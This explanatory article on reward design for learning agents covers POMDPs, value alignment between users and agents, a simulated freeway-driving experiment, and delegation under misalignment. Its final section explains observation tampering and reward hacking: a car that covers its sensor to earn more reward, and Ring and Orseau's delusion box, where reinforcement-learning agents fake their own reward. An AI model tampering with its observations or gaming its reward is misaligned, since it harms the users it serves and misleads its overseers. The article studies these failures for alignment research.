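# Reward design for agents whose reward includes their own actions and observations

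## What is a reward over an agent's own actions and observations?

An artificial agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, usually to do a job for somebody. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, the designer writes a reward function instead of specifying what the agent should do at each moment. The reward function is a rule that gives the agent a number for what it has done and observed. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. The user is the person the agent works for. The designer and user may be the same person, but they can also be different people, as when a carmaker's engineers write rewards for cars that strangers will ride in.

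A user and an agent have access to different parts of the world. A passenger cares about arriving on time and unhurt, and perhaps about the fishbowl on the back seat, while the car has a speedometer, some range sensors and its controls. *User-agent value alignment* (Shapiro and Schachter, 2002) treats this as a case of the principal-agent problem, the problem of how to motivate a delegate whose interests differ from those of the person delegating. It adds that a user and a machine also lack a common frame for the problem, because the machine can sense and do only a limited number of things.

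### The loop of observing and acting

At each step the agent takes an action and the environment produces an observation, which is whatever the agent's sensors or inputs report. In a simple example from *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021), there are several coins, each possibly biased. An action picks a coin and tosses it, and the observation is heads or tails. In the paper's second example, the agent is a dialogue system whose actions are the messages it sends and whose observations are the messages it receives.

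The history is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy assigns probabilities to the possible next actions, given the history. Neither definition depends on how the environment works internally. For some purposes, the designer can also ignore those internal workings and treat the next observation as drawn from probabilities set by the history and the latest action.

For other purposes, we need to describe what happens inside the environment. The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what happens next. It is hidden when the observations do not reveal it. On a road, for example, the state includes whether the driver ahead is about to brake. The standard model of an environment with hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a set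 of observations, the probabilities of moving between states, the probabilities of each observation, and a reward. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) points out that actions in a POMDP can depend only on past observations and actions, not directly on the state.

User utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user. It depends on features of the world (describable aspects of a situation, such as arrival time or the distance to the car ahead), whether or not the agent can sense them. The forum post *Utility versus Reward function* explains that an agent receives reward as it goes along, while utility is not received at all and just ranks how the world might turn out.

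### Four forms of reward

A designer can make the reward depend on the state alone, R(s), as in "ten points while the fishbowl is upright", or on the state and the action together, R(s,a), as in taking off a point for every lane change. The agent knows its own actions, so including them doesn't make the reward harder to compute. But both forms depend on the state, which the agent may not know. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) points out that an agent that doesn't know the state doesn't know its own reward either.

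The agent can estimate its reward. *Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (2018) describes the usual method, in which the agent keeps a belief state b that assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation, the agent updates these probabilities using where the action could have led and how well the observation fits each state, then rescales them to sum to one. The expected reward of an action is the sum of R(s,a) × b(s) over all states. Suppose an upright bowl gives a reward of 10 and a spilled one gives −50, and the car believes the bowl is upright with 90% probability. The expected reward is 9 − 5 = 4. For this calculation, the car needs a list of the possible states, a starting distribution over them, and the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities. If the designer supplied poor probabilities, the estimate is wrong, and the car's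 own experience may never reveal the error.

An agent can compute a reward on observation and action, r(o,a), from its latest observation and action, without a model of the world or any memory. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the most recent experience.

Formulations differ in who computes the reward. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the environment sends the reward as a designated signal. Lu and colleagues instead make it a function of actions and observations, and note that the function may simply copy a signal contained in the observation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) also treats a case in which the designer has a separate stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's, and scores the agent on that. A designer who can see the fishbowl can reward the car for keeping it upright, even though the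 car can't see it. This works only while a person or an extra instrument keeps watching the bowl.

The last and most expressive form is a reward on the whole history, R(h). Bowling and colleagues assume that a person's preferences over histories, and over gambles between them, satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The axioms guarantee that some utility function u on histories represents those preferences. The reward for one more step t after history h is then u(h followed by t) − u(h). Summing these differences along a history cancels everything except the utility of the whole history, so maximising the sum maximises u.

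The drawback is that the agent must remember every action and observation, which a bounded agent may be unable to do. The rule is also hard to write down. *Generalized Object Search* (2023), on robots that look for things, calls it inconvenient to state a goal directly on the sequence of actions and observations. With ten possible observations and six actions, there are about 6 × 10^17 different ten-step histories for the rule to cover.

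A reward of the form r(o,a) is not always enough. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate a theorem they published with five colleagues in 2021. For any finite environment of the standard fully observed kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no Markov reward can reproduce. For example, suppose a car drives along two stretches of a two-lane road, and its passenger does not mind which lane it takes as long as it stays in the one it started in. The reward for taking the left lane on the second stretch would have to depend on which lane the car took on the first, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that.

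Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition under which a Markov reward suffices. Besides the four classical axioms, preferences must satisfy a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It amounts to requiring

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. Putting the same first step in front of two different continuations may shrink the difference between them but can never reverse it. The passenger's preference does reverse: after a left the better continuation is left, after a right it is right. The cure is to enlarge what counts as the latest experience, here by letting the observation include the lane the car started in. Designers do this all the time, and so the line between r(o,a) and R(h) is partly a matter of how much memory they pack into an observation.

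Both forms are rewards over the agent's own actions and observations, because the agent can compute either from what it has registered.

### Why the designer has a problem

The agent receives only a stream of observations, so, as Abel and Ho argue, whatever it wants must take the form of steering its own observable experience. The user's utility depends on the world, so the designer has to translate it into a reward over the agent's experience. In principle, this is always possible for a task of known, finite length. *Utility versus Reward function* gives a method that starts with any fixed reference policy. After each step, the reward is the change in the user's expected utility, assuming the agent follows the reference policy from then on. When these rewards are summed, the intermediate values again cancel, leaving the expected utility of the final history minus a constant. The policy with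 the highest expected reward therefore also has the highest expected utility.

The equivalence holds only if the probabilities are exactly right. It can also fail when the task has no end. Suppose utility is positive if the agent chooses action A forever and zero if it ever chooses B, and the reference policy is "always B". Expected utility under that policy is zero after every history, so every reward is zero, and the agent has no incentive to choose A forever, which is the only way to get positive utility.

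The designer of a real car has to work without a complete probability model of traffic or a full account of a passenger's utility over whole worlds. Instead, the designer has a list of features the user cares about and a list of features the agent can register, and the two overlap poorly. The user's list includes the fish, which no sensor on the car detects. The agent's list includes the relative speed of a car in the next lane, which the passenger values only for what it implies about a crash. In practice, the designer looks for surrogate features, which the agent can register and which stand in for what the user cares about. Their adequacy depends on two conditions that Shapiro named structural alignment (the agent can affect the user's utility only through features its reward also depends on) and functional alignment (the action with the highest expected reward is always the one the user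 would prefer).

### Four drivers with one skill

Icarus is a programming language for agents that learn, and Shapiro's group tried it on a simulated freeway. *Separating Skills from Preference* (Shapiro and Langley, 2002) first reported the experiment with four drivers, and *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents* (Shapiro and Gervasio) describes it alongside the rest of the Icarus work.

The simulator ran several hundred cars on a three-lane loop with no entrances or exits. One car learned how to drive, while the others followed a fixed rule that mapped situations to actions. The learning car sensed whether there was a car in each of six neighbouring positions and, if so, its relative speed. It also received the gaps in front and behind, its target speed, and whether a lane change was safe. It could take six actions: speed up by two miles per hour, slow down by two, cruise, change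 lane left, change lane right, or brake in an emergency, which instantly slowed it enough to avoid hitting the car in front.

The driving skill was a short program that the car ran from the top on every cycle. If a collision was imminent, the car braked. If a slower car was ahead in its lane, it could move left, move right, slow down or cruise, but not speed up. The next rules covered reaching target speed and responding to a faster car coming up behind, and the default was to cruise. When the program allowed more than one option, the car estimated the future reward of each, counting later rewards for less, and took the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate was a linear function of current observations, and the SHARSHA learning algorithm corrected the estimates as the car drove.

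The researchers kept the skill fixed and changed only the reward. Each of the four reward functions was a weighted sum of some of the features below. The sign shows whether more of a feature raised (+) or lowered (−) the reward.

| Feature | Kind | Airport | Safe | Goldfish | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impact, car ahead | observation | | + | | − |
| Time to impact, car behind | observation | | + | | − |
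| Deviation from target speed | observation | − | | | − |
| Slowing down | own action | | | − | |
| Speeding up | own action | | | − | |
| Changing lanes | own action | | | − | |

The first three features are quantities the car can compute from its sensors. The last three are the car's own actions, so the goldfish reward, named after an imaginary fishbowl carried as luggage, needs no sensing. None of the four rewards has a term for arrival time, injury or the fish. Deviation from target speed is a proxy for lateness, time to impact for injury, and manoeuvres for spilled water.

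The four cars learned very different ways of driving. The safe driver kept the longest following distance. It also strayed furthest from its target speed, apparently because it kept adjusting its speed to stay clear of other cars. Its reward did not include deviation from the target speed. The goldfish driver made the fewest cutoffs, meaning lane changes in front of a faster vehicle, yet it had the shortest following distance, close to the airport driver's. Shapiro and Gervasio attribute this to a cruise-control effect, in which a car that resists changing speed gradually closes in on the one in front. The reckless driver sought out near misses, which earned it reward.

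Changing the reward alone can therefore produce a different driver. But the experiment had no passengers and compared the four drivers on only five measures in one simulator, so it provides no evidence that any of them would please the person it was designed for. The goldfish result looks especially worrying, because someone with a fishbowl on the seat would probably not choose to tailgate.

### What the skill keeps out of reach

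The experiment tested the hypothesis that an effective way to build intelligent agents is to encode the legal alternatives separately from preferences over them. Shapiro and his colleagues call this the separation hypothesis. Chess programs have long worked this way, with all-or-none rules for which moves are legal and a numeric score for how good they are. In Icarus, the skill encodes the legal alternatives and the reward shapes the preferences.

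Reward affects only the choices that the skill leaves open, so the skill limits what a bad reward can do. The reckless driver earned reward for short times to impact, and an agent free to choose any action at any moment might have learned to ram the car in front. The reckless driver could not, because the skill's first rule made it brake before the reward could affect its choice.

Shapiro and Gervasio conclude that this frees designers to construct reward functions without constraint, which seems too strong. The reckless car stayed within the legal options and still drove in a way no passenger would want. The protection also depends on the quality of the rules and of the sensors that trigger them. Somebody has to write correct rules for every situation in which a bad choice would be serious, which is manageable on a simulated loop with six actions but may not be in a more complex setting.

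The separation also made learning much faster. In another experiment, the group compared the structured skill with a "flat" plan that allowed every feasible action in every situation, under the same reward function. The flat plan contained more than 20,000 combinations of state and action, and the structured one exactly 24. The structured car learned about a hundred times faster. The researchers had expected it to learn faster but end up with less reward, since it had fewer policies to choose from, yet it was still ahead after 250,000 iterations. With unlimited time, the flat learner could find a better policy among its larger set of options, but it did not find one in any reasonable period.

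## When does maximising such a reward serve the user?

The four freeway rewards had no proven link to a passenger's utility. Work on value alignment by Shapiro's group provides such a link by setting a condition on the features in a reward and a rule for choosing its numbers. An agent that maximises a reward built this way also maximises the user's expected utility.

*Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives* (Schoppers and Shapiro, 1998), a forerunner of this work, kept the user's objective outside the agent. It modelled a system that moves randomly among a set of states, with the agent influencing some of the probabilities. The user scores performance by measures such as safety and throughput, which the agent may not be able to perceive. The designer calculates how small changes in those probabilities would affect the average score over time, improves the agent accordingly,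 and repeats. This method needs a designer to make each revision. An agent that learns by itself needs something it can compute from its own experience, so the later work moves the user's objective into the reward.

### The condition and the proof

Let x be the features the reward depends on, and y the features that determine the user's utility U. For a car, x might be the lane and the gap to the vehicle in front, and y might be whether the car crashes and how late it arrives.

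In their summary of the result, Shapiro and Gervasio describe structural alignment as a conditional independence relation. Anyone who already knew x would learn nothing more about U from the agent's actions and observations. If a is the action and o is everything the agent has observed, the condition implies

E[U | x, a, o] = E[U | x],

where E[U | x] is the average utility over all the situations in which the features take the values x.

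The designer then sets the reward equal to that average: R(x) = E[U | x]. In practice this means a series of assessments, each matching the reward for a situation as the agent perceives it to the user's expected utility for the corresponding situation in the world. Shapiro and Gervasio give the result in words, and the algebra here is a reconstruction from their summary. For an agent that has observed o and is considering action a, with sums running over all values of x,

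E[R | a, o] = Σ P(x | a, o) × E[U | x]

= Σ P(x | a, o) × E[U | x, a, o]

= E[U | a, o].

The first line is the definition of expected reward. The second uses structural alignment to replace one average with another. The third is the law of iterated expectations. Averaging utility within each case, then averaging those results weighted by the probability of each case, gives the overall average.

So expected reward equals expected utility for every action, and the same actions maximise both, a property called functional alignment.

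Functional alignment does not require equality, since tripling every reward would leave the agent's choices unchanged. A reward can even be functionally aligned by luck. With only two actions, for example, an arbitrary reward will often rank them correctly. Structural alignment lets the designer get the correct ranking by construction.

### A car with two lanes

Suppose a collision lowers the passenger's utility by 1,000 units and driving in the slow lane lowers it by 5. The car senses the gap ahead and can stay in its lane or move to the slow one. With made-up but plausible risks, the rewards are as follows.

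| Gap ahead | Choice | Collision risk | Expected collision cost | Slow-lane cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Stay | 0.02 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| Short | Slow lane | 0.002 | 2 | 5 | −7 |
| Long | Stay | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Long | Slow lane | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 5 | −5.2 |

A car that maximises this reward moves over when the gap is short and stays in its lane when the gap is long, as the passenger would want. The car can't sense a collision before it happens, so the reward uses the gap and the lane together as a proxy for one.

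Now suppose the designer bases the reward on the gap alone. For a short gap, if the car moves over with probability p, the passenger's expected utility is −20 + 13p, which can be anything from −20 to −7. A short gap therefore has no single correct reward, because the expected utility depends on the behaviour that the reward is supposed to determine.

A designer could easily make this mistake with real data. They might record a careful human driver who always moves over when the gap is short, find an average utility of −7 for short gaps, and use that as the reward. The car would earn −7 in either lane, so it would have no reason to move over, even though staying would give the passenger −20. The reward would also understate how bad it is to let the gap shrink. If the car stays in its lane, going from a long gap to a short one lowers the passenger's utility by 19.5, but it would lower the reward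 by only 6.5.

Adding the lane to the reward fixes this, but the reward can still fail in a subtler way. Suppose it rains on one trip in twenty and the car has a rain sensor. When it rains and the gap is long, the collision risk is 0.008 if the car stays in its lane and 0.002 if it moves to the slow lane. On dry days, the risk is about 0.0001 in either lane. Averaged over all weather, the long-gap risks are still about 0.0005 and 0.0002, so the table doesn't change. But on a rainy day with a long gap, staying is worth −8 to the passenger and moving is worth −7, while the car still compares −0.5 with −5.2 and stays.

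This car fails the conditional independence test for structural alignment, because its rain sensor carries information about U beyond what the gap and the lane provide. It would pass a looser causal test, since its choice affects the passenger only through the lane, which is in the reward. But the proof needs the independence version, so a designer should check that one. Without the rain sensor, the same reward would be correct, and staying would be the car's best choice given the information it had.

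### Checking the condition on a graph

A designer who knows only which variables influence which can often check independence on a diagram, whereas calculating it requires all the probabilities. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and the utility. The method builds on earlier work on influence diagrams, including Shachter's.

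The test, called d-separation, uses a set Z of variables whose values we know. A path between two other variables is blocked if it runs through a member of Z in a chain (A → Z → B) or a fork (A ← Z → B). It is also blocked if two of its arrows meet at a variable W (A → W ← B), unless Z contains W or a variable downstream of W. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z.

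In the lane example, arrows run from gap, lane and rain to collision, and from collision and lane to utility. The decision about which lane to take also depends on the sensors. If Z contains only the gap, the path from lane through collision to utility is open. Adding the lane to Z closes that path but leaves the path from rain through collision to utility open. The reward passes the test if Z also contains rain.

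If the car also observes which radio station is playing, the designer can leave that out. The station could affect utility only by influencing the car's choice of lane, and Z already contains the lane. Everitt and colleagues call such an observation nonrequisite. Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Their diagram assumes that gender has no effect on grades, so gender adds nothing once the high school is known. They prove that, for a single decision, the test finds every useless observation that can be identified from the diagram's structure alone.

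The test is reliable only if the diagram is correct. If a designer forgets that rain affects braking, they will draw no arrow from rain to collision, and the reward will wrongly pass the test.

Another of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect both clicks and the user's opinions. If we add a user who cares whether their opinions are manipulated, structural alignment fails, because there is an open path from posts through opinions to the user's utility, and knowing the number of clicks doesn't block it.

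Maximising a reward that omits something the user values can harm the user. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world in which the user gets utility from L attributes but the agent's reward depends on only some of them. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute can mean taking from another. As a simple illustration, suppose an agent divides 100 units of resources between two attributes, and the user's utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. An even split gives the user about 14.1. If the reward is only the square root of the first amount, the agent puts all 100 units into the first attribute. Its reward rises from about 7.1 to 10, while the user's utility falls from about 14.1 to 10.

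### Why a suitable reward always exists

Shapiro and Schachter claim that a designer can always create the conditions for trust between a user and an agent, even without a common frame. Their proof is constructive. If no small set of features passes the test, the designer can let x be the full history of actions and observations. Because x already contains the agent's actions and observations, they add no information beyond x. Structural alignment then holds automatically, and the reward is R(h) = E[U | h].

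This also solves the problem with the short gap. Because the history includes what the car did, the designer no longer has to guess its behaviour to compute the average. But the designer must make sure the history is complete. If the car also receives traffic warnings that the designer left out of x, those warnings can influence its choices and carry information about U, and the problem comes back.

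An agent can serve the user without sensing everything the user cares about. A car with no fish sensor can still be aligned with a passenger who has a fishbowl on the seat. Two hard stops in the history h make a spill more likely, so they lower E[U | h]. The car can't respond to what has happened to this fish, but it can drive in the way that is best for fish on average.

This requires an assessment for every possible history. Shapiro and Gervasio concede that the problem can become quite large unless good surrogate features make x smaller.

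### What the guarantee covers

Shapiro and Gervasio call the consequence the "be all you can be" guarantee. An aligned agent will do everything it can to maximise the user's utility, and the user knows this before the agent is deployed to learn. The proof holds for every action, so nobody needs to predict which policy the agent will learn. They say this turns the problem of verifying behaviour into a discussion about whether the values are aligned.

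An agent that does "everything it possibly can" for its user may still not do much. How much it does depends on its sensors, its available actions, the skill that limits its choices, and whether it finds the best policy. Shapiro proved that the SHARSHA algorithm converges under a common set of Markov assumptions, but convergence takes time, and an agent that learns by trial and error may do many things its user dislikes along the way. If an agent can never optimise fully, the reward that is right for a perfect optimiser may not be the best one to give it.

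The guarantee is still useful for comparing agents. Shapiro and Schachter finish with several distinctions that let a user rank agents by the expected quality of their behaviour. The lane example shows how one such ranking could work. Suppose short and long gaps are equally common, and consider three cars, each aligned given what it can sense and do:

- A car that senses the gap and can change lanes averages (−7 − 0.5) / 2 = −3.75.
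- A car that can change lanes but can't sense the gap does best by always using the slow lane, and averages (−7 − 5.2) / 2 = −6.1.
- A car that can't change lanes averages (−20 − 0.5) / 2 = −10.25.

The numbers are comparable because each reward is in units of the passenger's utility. If the designer keeps the reward aligned, adding a sensor or an action can't make the best available policy worse, because the agent could always ignore it. Adding the rain sensor did harm only because the designer didn't update the reward.

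We can also bound the loss from an imperfect reward. If the expected reward of each action is within ε of its true expected utility, the agent can overrate a bad action by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε, so the action it chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best. With a short gap, the expected utilities of the two options differ by 13, so errors of less than 6.5 don't change the agent's choice. With a long gap, they differ by 4.7, so the limit is 2.35. A designer can therefore use fairly rough reward values when the options are far apart.

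### From one decision to many

A real trip involves thousands of decisions rather than the single one in the lane example. If the user's utility is a sum over moments, the designer can apply the same rule to each moment, and the expected sum of rewards will equal the user's expected utility. The agent also has to weigh early and late rewards as the user would. The Icarus cars gave later rewards less weight, which would misrepresent a passenger who minds a crash at the end of the trip as much as a crash at the start.

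Some utilities don't divide naturally into amounts for each step. For example, a passenger either catches a flight or misses it. Rewarding the agent with the expected utility of the whole trip at every step would count the same flight thousands of times. The designer could instead give the full reward at the end, or reward the change in expected utility at each step, using the reference-policy method described earlier.

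That method is one half of an equivalence proved in *Utility versus Reward function*. The other half goes from reward to utility. If a task has a known, finite length, and the utility of a world is defined as the total reward along the agent's history in that world, then a reward maximiser and a maximiser of this utility will choose the same policies. Neither construction is unique. In particular, utility can vary among worlds that share a history, as long as their average utility stays the same. This agrees with Shapiro and Schachter's solution, in which a reward on histories can convey only the average utility of the worlds that share each history.

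When the interaction has no fixed end, the equivalence is only partial. Every bounded, discounted reward still corresponds to a bounded utility, but a bounded utility corresponds to such a reward only if its expected value under the reference policy "asymptotically ignores the future", meaning roughly that later events matter less and less as the history grows. The earlier example, in which utility depends on choosing A forever, fails this condition because the next choice could always lose all the utility, however long the history.

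Even when the condition holds, the rewards may have to grow without limit. Suppose choosing A at step t adds 1/t² to the user's utility. These additions total less than 1.65 however long the agent runs. But if the agent discounts by 10% per step, the designer has to inflate later rewards to cancel the discount. The correct reward for choosing A is then about 4 at step 100 and about 35,000 at step 200, growth that no practical learning algorithm would handle well.

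### How safe are the assumptions?

The proof uses the same probabilities, from the designer's model of the world, to set the reward and to judge the result. If the designer's probabilities are wrong, the agent maximises what the designer believed would be good for the user.

Learning fixes only part of this. The agent can discover from experience how its actions affect x, such as how often braking leads to a longer gap, but not how good x is for the user, because it never receives U. If drivers start following one another more closely or tyres get worse, the same gap becomes more dangerous, but the reward for it stays the same.

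On an average day, this car has a decent margin for error in the assumed risks. With a long gap, the passenger would prefer the slow lane only if the risk of staying were above 0.0052, about ten times the assumed figure. With a short gap, staying would be better only if its risk were below 0.007, about a third of the assumed figure. This margin can mislead, because in the rain example the average risk was correct and the car still chose wrongly on the days when the choice mattered.

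**The user's judgement.** It seems unrealistic to ask a passenger for E[U | x] directly. How good is a 20-metre gap in the left lane? To answer, the passenger would have to estimate the chance of a crash and weigh it against a delay, all at once. Splitting the question helps:

E[U | x] = Σ P(y | x) × U(y).

The passenger supplies U(y), the value of crashes and delays, while P(y | x) comes from accident data and engineers. In the lane example, the passenger sets the penalties of 1,000 and 5 but not the risks.

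It doesn't remove the difficulty entirely. People find it hard to say how many times worse a crash is than a five-minute delay, and a passenger who misunderstands what the car's controls do may not be able to give sensible answers. Engineers also need data on the features that matter, and nobody keeps statistics on some of them, such as fishbowls.

**Stable preferences.** The proof assumes a fixed utility function. Suppose the passenger is late for a flight, and the penalty for the slow lane rises from 5 to 25. With a short gap, moving over is now worth −27 and staying is worth −20, so staying becomes the better choice. This happens whenever the penalty exceeds 18.

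A designer can handle this by making "in a hurry" a feature and giving the passenger a button to press. That works when preferences vary with circumstances, but less well when the agent changes what the user wants, as the recommender does when it shifts people's opinions. The mathematics can't determine whether the reward should reflect the opinions the user started with or the ones the recommender gave them, because someone has to choose U first.

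*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more broadly to a "preferentist" approach, which holds, among other things, that a utility function is a good model of human behaviour, that rational agency means maximising expected utility, and that aligning an AI system with one person means matching that person's preferences. Shapiro and Schachter's result relies heavily on the last two assumptions. It relies less on the first, because the designer asks the user for utilities instead of inferring them from behaviour. But E[U | x] still has no clear meaning unless the user's answers form a coherent utility function.

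### Does the user need full alignment?

We often delegate to people whose interests differ from ours. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay. The client hires the adviser anyway, because the adviser's competence is worth more than the fees. The paper argues that the same reasoning applies to AI systems. A user should weigh how well the agent's values match their own against the accuracy of its beliefs and the range of problems it can take on.

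Full alignment is necessary, or nearly so, for a user who wants to delegate any decision at all to the agent. If the user and the agent share the same utility, such delegation is rational only under what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust. This means that whenever the user learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the user must then expect it to be at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues take this theorem from Dorst and colleagues (2021).

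They then prove a result for agents whose utility may differ from the user's. If the user would strictly prefer one act to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must strictly prefer it too. This is close to functional alignment, extended to every decision the user might face.

The proof turns any disagreement between the user and the agent into a decision where the user does worse by delegating. Suppose the agent might have a profile of beliefs and values for which the user would prefer act a and the agent would prefer b. We can then construct a choice between two new acts that give a and b respectively if the agent has that profile, and the same default result if it doesn't. An agent with that profile picks the act that gives b, and the user gains nothing in the other cases to offset the loss. This requires a rich enough set of possible acts, because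 the constructed choice must be one the user could face.

Restricting the agent to one kind of decision can remove the problem. Herrmann and colleagues describe a bet on rain that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. The user thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent will say either 60% or 40%, but the user believes these estimates are far too cautious, and that rain is certain if the agent says 60% and impossible if it says 40%. The user should therefore let the agent decide, whatever the price. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the user expects the agent to buy only when it will rain, and at any other price to do no worse than the user would alone. They can still disagree after the agent gives its estimate. If it says 60% and the bet costs 0.90, the agent refuses the bet, but the user would now accept it.

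In another example, misaligned values outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she opens it, because it is worth 2 on average. Bob learns one of the values that isn't in the box before deciding whether to open it. If he had Alice's utility, he would get her 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff from opening the box is either Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal probability. In the first case, he always opens it. In the second, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5. Alice would average 1.92 if Bob decided, slightly less than she gets alone, so Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she shouldn't delegate.

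Misalignment affects Bob's choices here only if it is large enough. If his payoff were higher than Alice's by less than 1, or lower by less than 1.5, he would still make exactly the choices that she would want him to make with his information.

The same reasoning applies to the car that ignores its rain sensor. It loses 1 unit on each rainy long-gap decision. If it rains on one trip in twenty and half of all gaps are long, the car loses an average of 0.025 per decision. A human driver who handles rain properly but fails to notice one short gap in fifty and stays in lane loses 13 units each time, or an average of 0.13 per decision. The misaligned car is therefore the better driver. In a city where it rained every day, though, the car would lose 0.5 per decision and the human would be better. To make this comparison, a user needs to know roughly how the car is misaligned and where it will be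 driving.

Delegating can change which problems come up, which complicates matters when the agent has options the user lacks. Herrmann and colleagues describe Alice and Bob, who have identical beliefs and values. Alice has three boxes, and Bob has the same three plus two more that have only positive payoffs. Each person's score is losses minus gains, with missed gains counted as losses, so lower is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57. Herrmann and colleagues add that Alice would happily pay Bob a fee smaller than the difference of 1.46.

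That seems slightly too generous, because the score isn't the same as what Alice receives. Her expected payoff is 0.67 by herself and 1.9 with Bob, a difference of 1.23, but their scores differ by 1.46. If Bob charged 1.30, the score would favour delegating, but Alice would be worse off than by herself. Access to better problems can still outweigh misalignment. Greater reach can also bring worse problems, such as the high-stakes automated negotiations Herrmann and colleagues mention, which a human would never have got into.

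The framework assumes that the user and the agent are both ideal expected utility maximisers, which, as the paper acknowledges, is rarely true, especially of neural networks. It also requires the user to have reasonable beliefs about the agent's values, accuracy and reach. For small, repeated decisions, the user can learn these by sometimes delegating and sometimes not, and in the paper's preliminary simulations this converged on the right choice. This kind of trial and error is a bad method when a mistake could be dangerous, such as when testing whether a car is safe in the rain.

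The user has the strongest case for full alignment when the agent will have broad authority or when the user can't predict what it will face. For a narrow job with known conditions, an imperfect reward may be good enough. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that we should also ask for whom a system is aligned enough, and what is given up to achieve that. In the lane example, U belongs to the passenger, so a driver in the slow lane who has to brake when the car moves over counts only as much as the passenger cares about them.

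## What if the agent can change what it observes?

So far, the lane car could change its gap reading only by changing the gap. Real agents usually have more control over their sensors, because sensors are part of the world the agents act on. Observation tampering means raising reward by changing an observation without changing what it was meant to measure.

### Covering the sensor

Suppose the gap is short 20% of the time, and the car can cover its sensor so that it always reads "long". As before, staying is worth −20 with a short gap and −0.5 with a long one, and moving over is worth −7 and −5.2 respectively. The designer's reward depends on the sensor reading and the lane, but not on whether the sensor is covered.

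| Plan | Expected reward | Passenger's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the sensor alone, move over when the gap is short | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Cover the sensor, stay in lane | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Cover the sensor, use the slow lane | −5.2 | −5.56 |

The car covers its sensor and stays in lane. It earns −0.5 every time, as if every gap were long. The passenger gets 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −4.4 on average.

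Structural alignment fails here because covering the sensor carries information about utility that the reading and the lane leave out. If the car reads "long" and stays, the passenger can expect −0.5 with an uncovered sensor and −4.4 with a covered one. The designer can fix this by adding covering to the features the reward depends on. Covering and staying then earns −4.4, so the car leaves its sensor alone. The designer doesn't need a special penalty for tampering, because the ordinary average already includes the harm.

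But the assessor has to estimate the −4.4. In a real log, the action might appear as a command with an uninformative name, and the assessor might not know what it does. Suppose the assessor assigns probability p to the command blinding the sensor, and otherwise expects it to do nothing. The assessed value of giving the command and staying is then −0.5 − 3.9p, which falls below −1.8 only if p is more than one third. If p is lower than that, the assessor will reward the car for blinding itself.

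A long history can help such an assessor. If p starts at 10% and the next ten readings are all "long", p rises to about 51% by Bayes' rule, because a working sensor would produce that run only about 11% of the time (treating the gaps as independent). The assessed value of staying then drops to about −2.5. Including the agent's actions in the reward therefore helps only if the assessor understands what those actions do or can infer it from later observations.

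### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of agent would tamper with their observations if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. Each action consists of an ordinary action on the environment and a small program for the box. The program can replace the environment's output with any observation the agent chooses. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged.

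The four types of agent resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists can use it to study what an agent would do with unlimited computing power. The four types differ mainly in what they get utility from.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r the average reward it expects from doing the real task if the box exists. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, while not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.5 from the real task needs to be about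 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations match a goal, and the utility halves with every step. If it can fake the right observations in one step but would need four to reach the goal without the box, it will use the box when P exceeds 1/8. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

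The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, since it may try the box but won't keep using it. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a stream it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that this makes it the best candidate for a generally intelligent agent. But an agent that values only information has no reason to do what a person wants, such as driving them to the airport.

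Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", and do not claim that all of them are theorems. Still, the conclusion about reinforcement learning is hard to avoid, because the argument assumes almost nothing about the agent except that it observes its reward.

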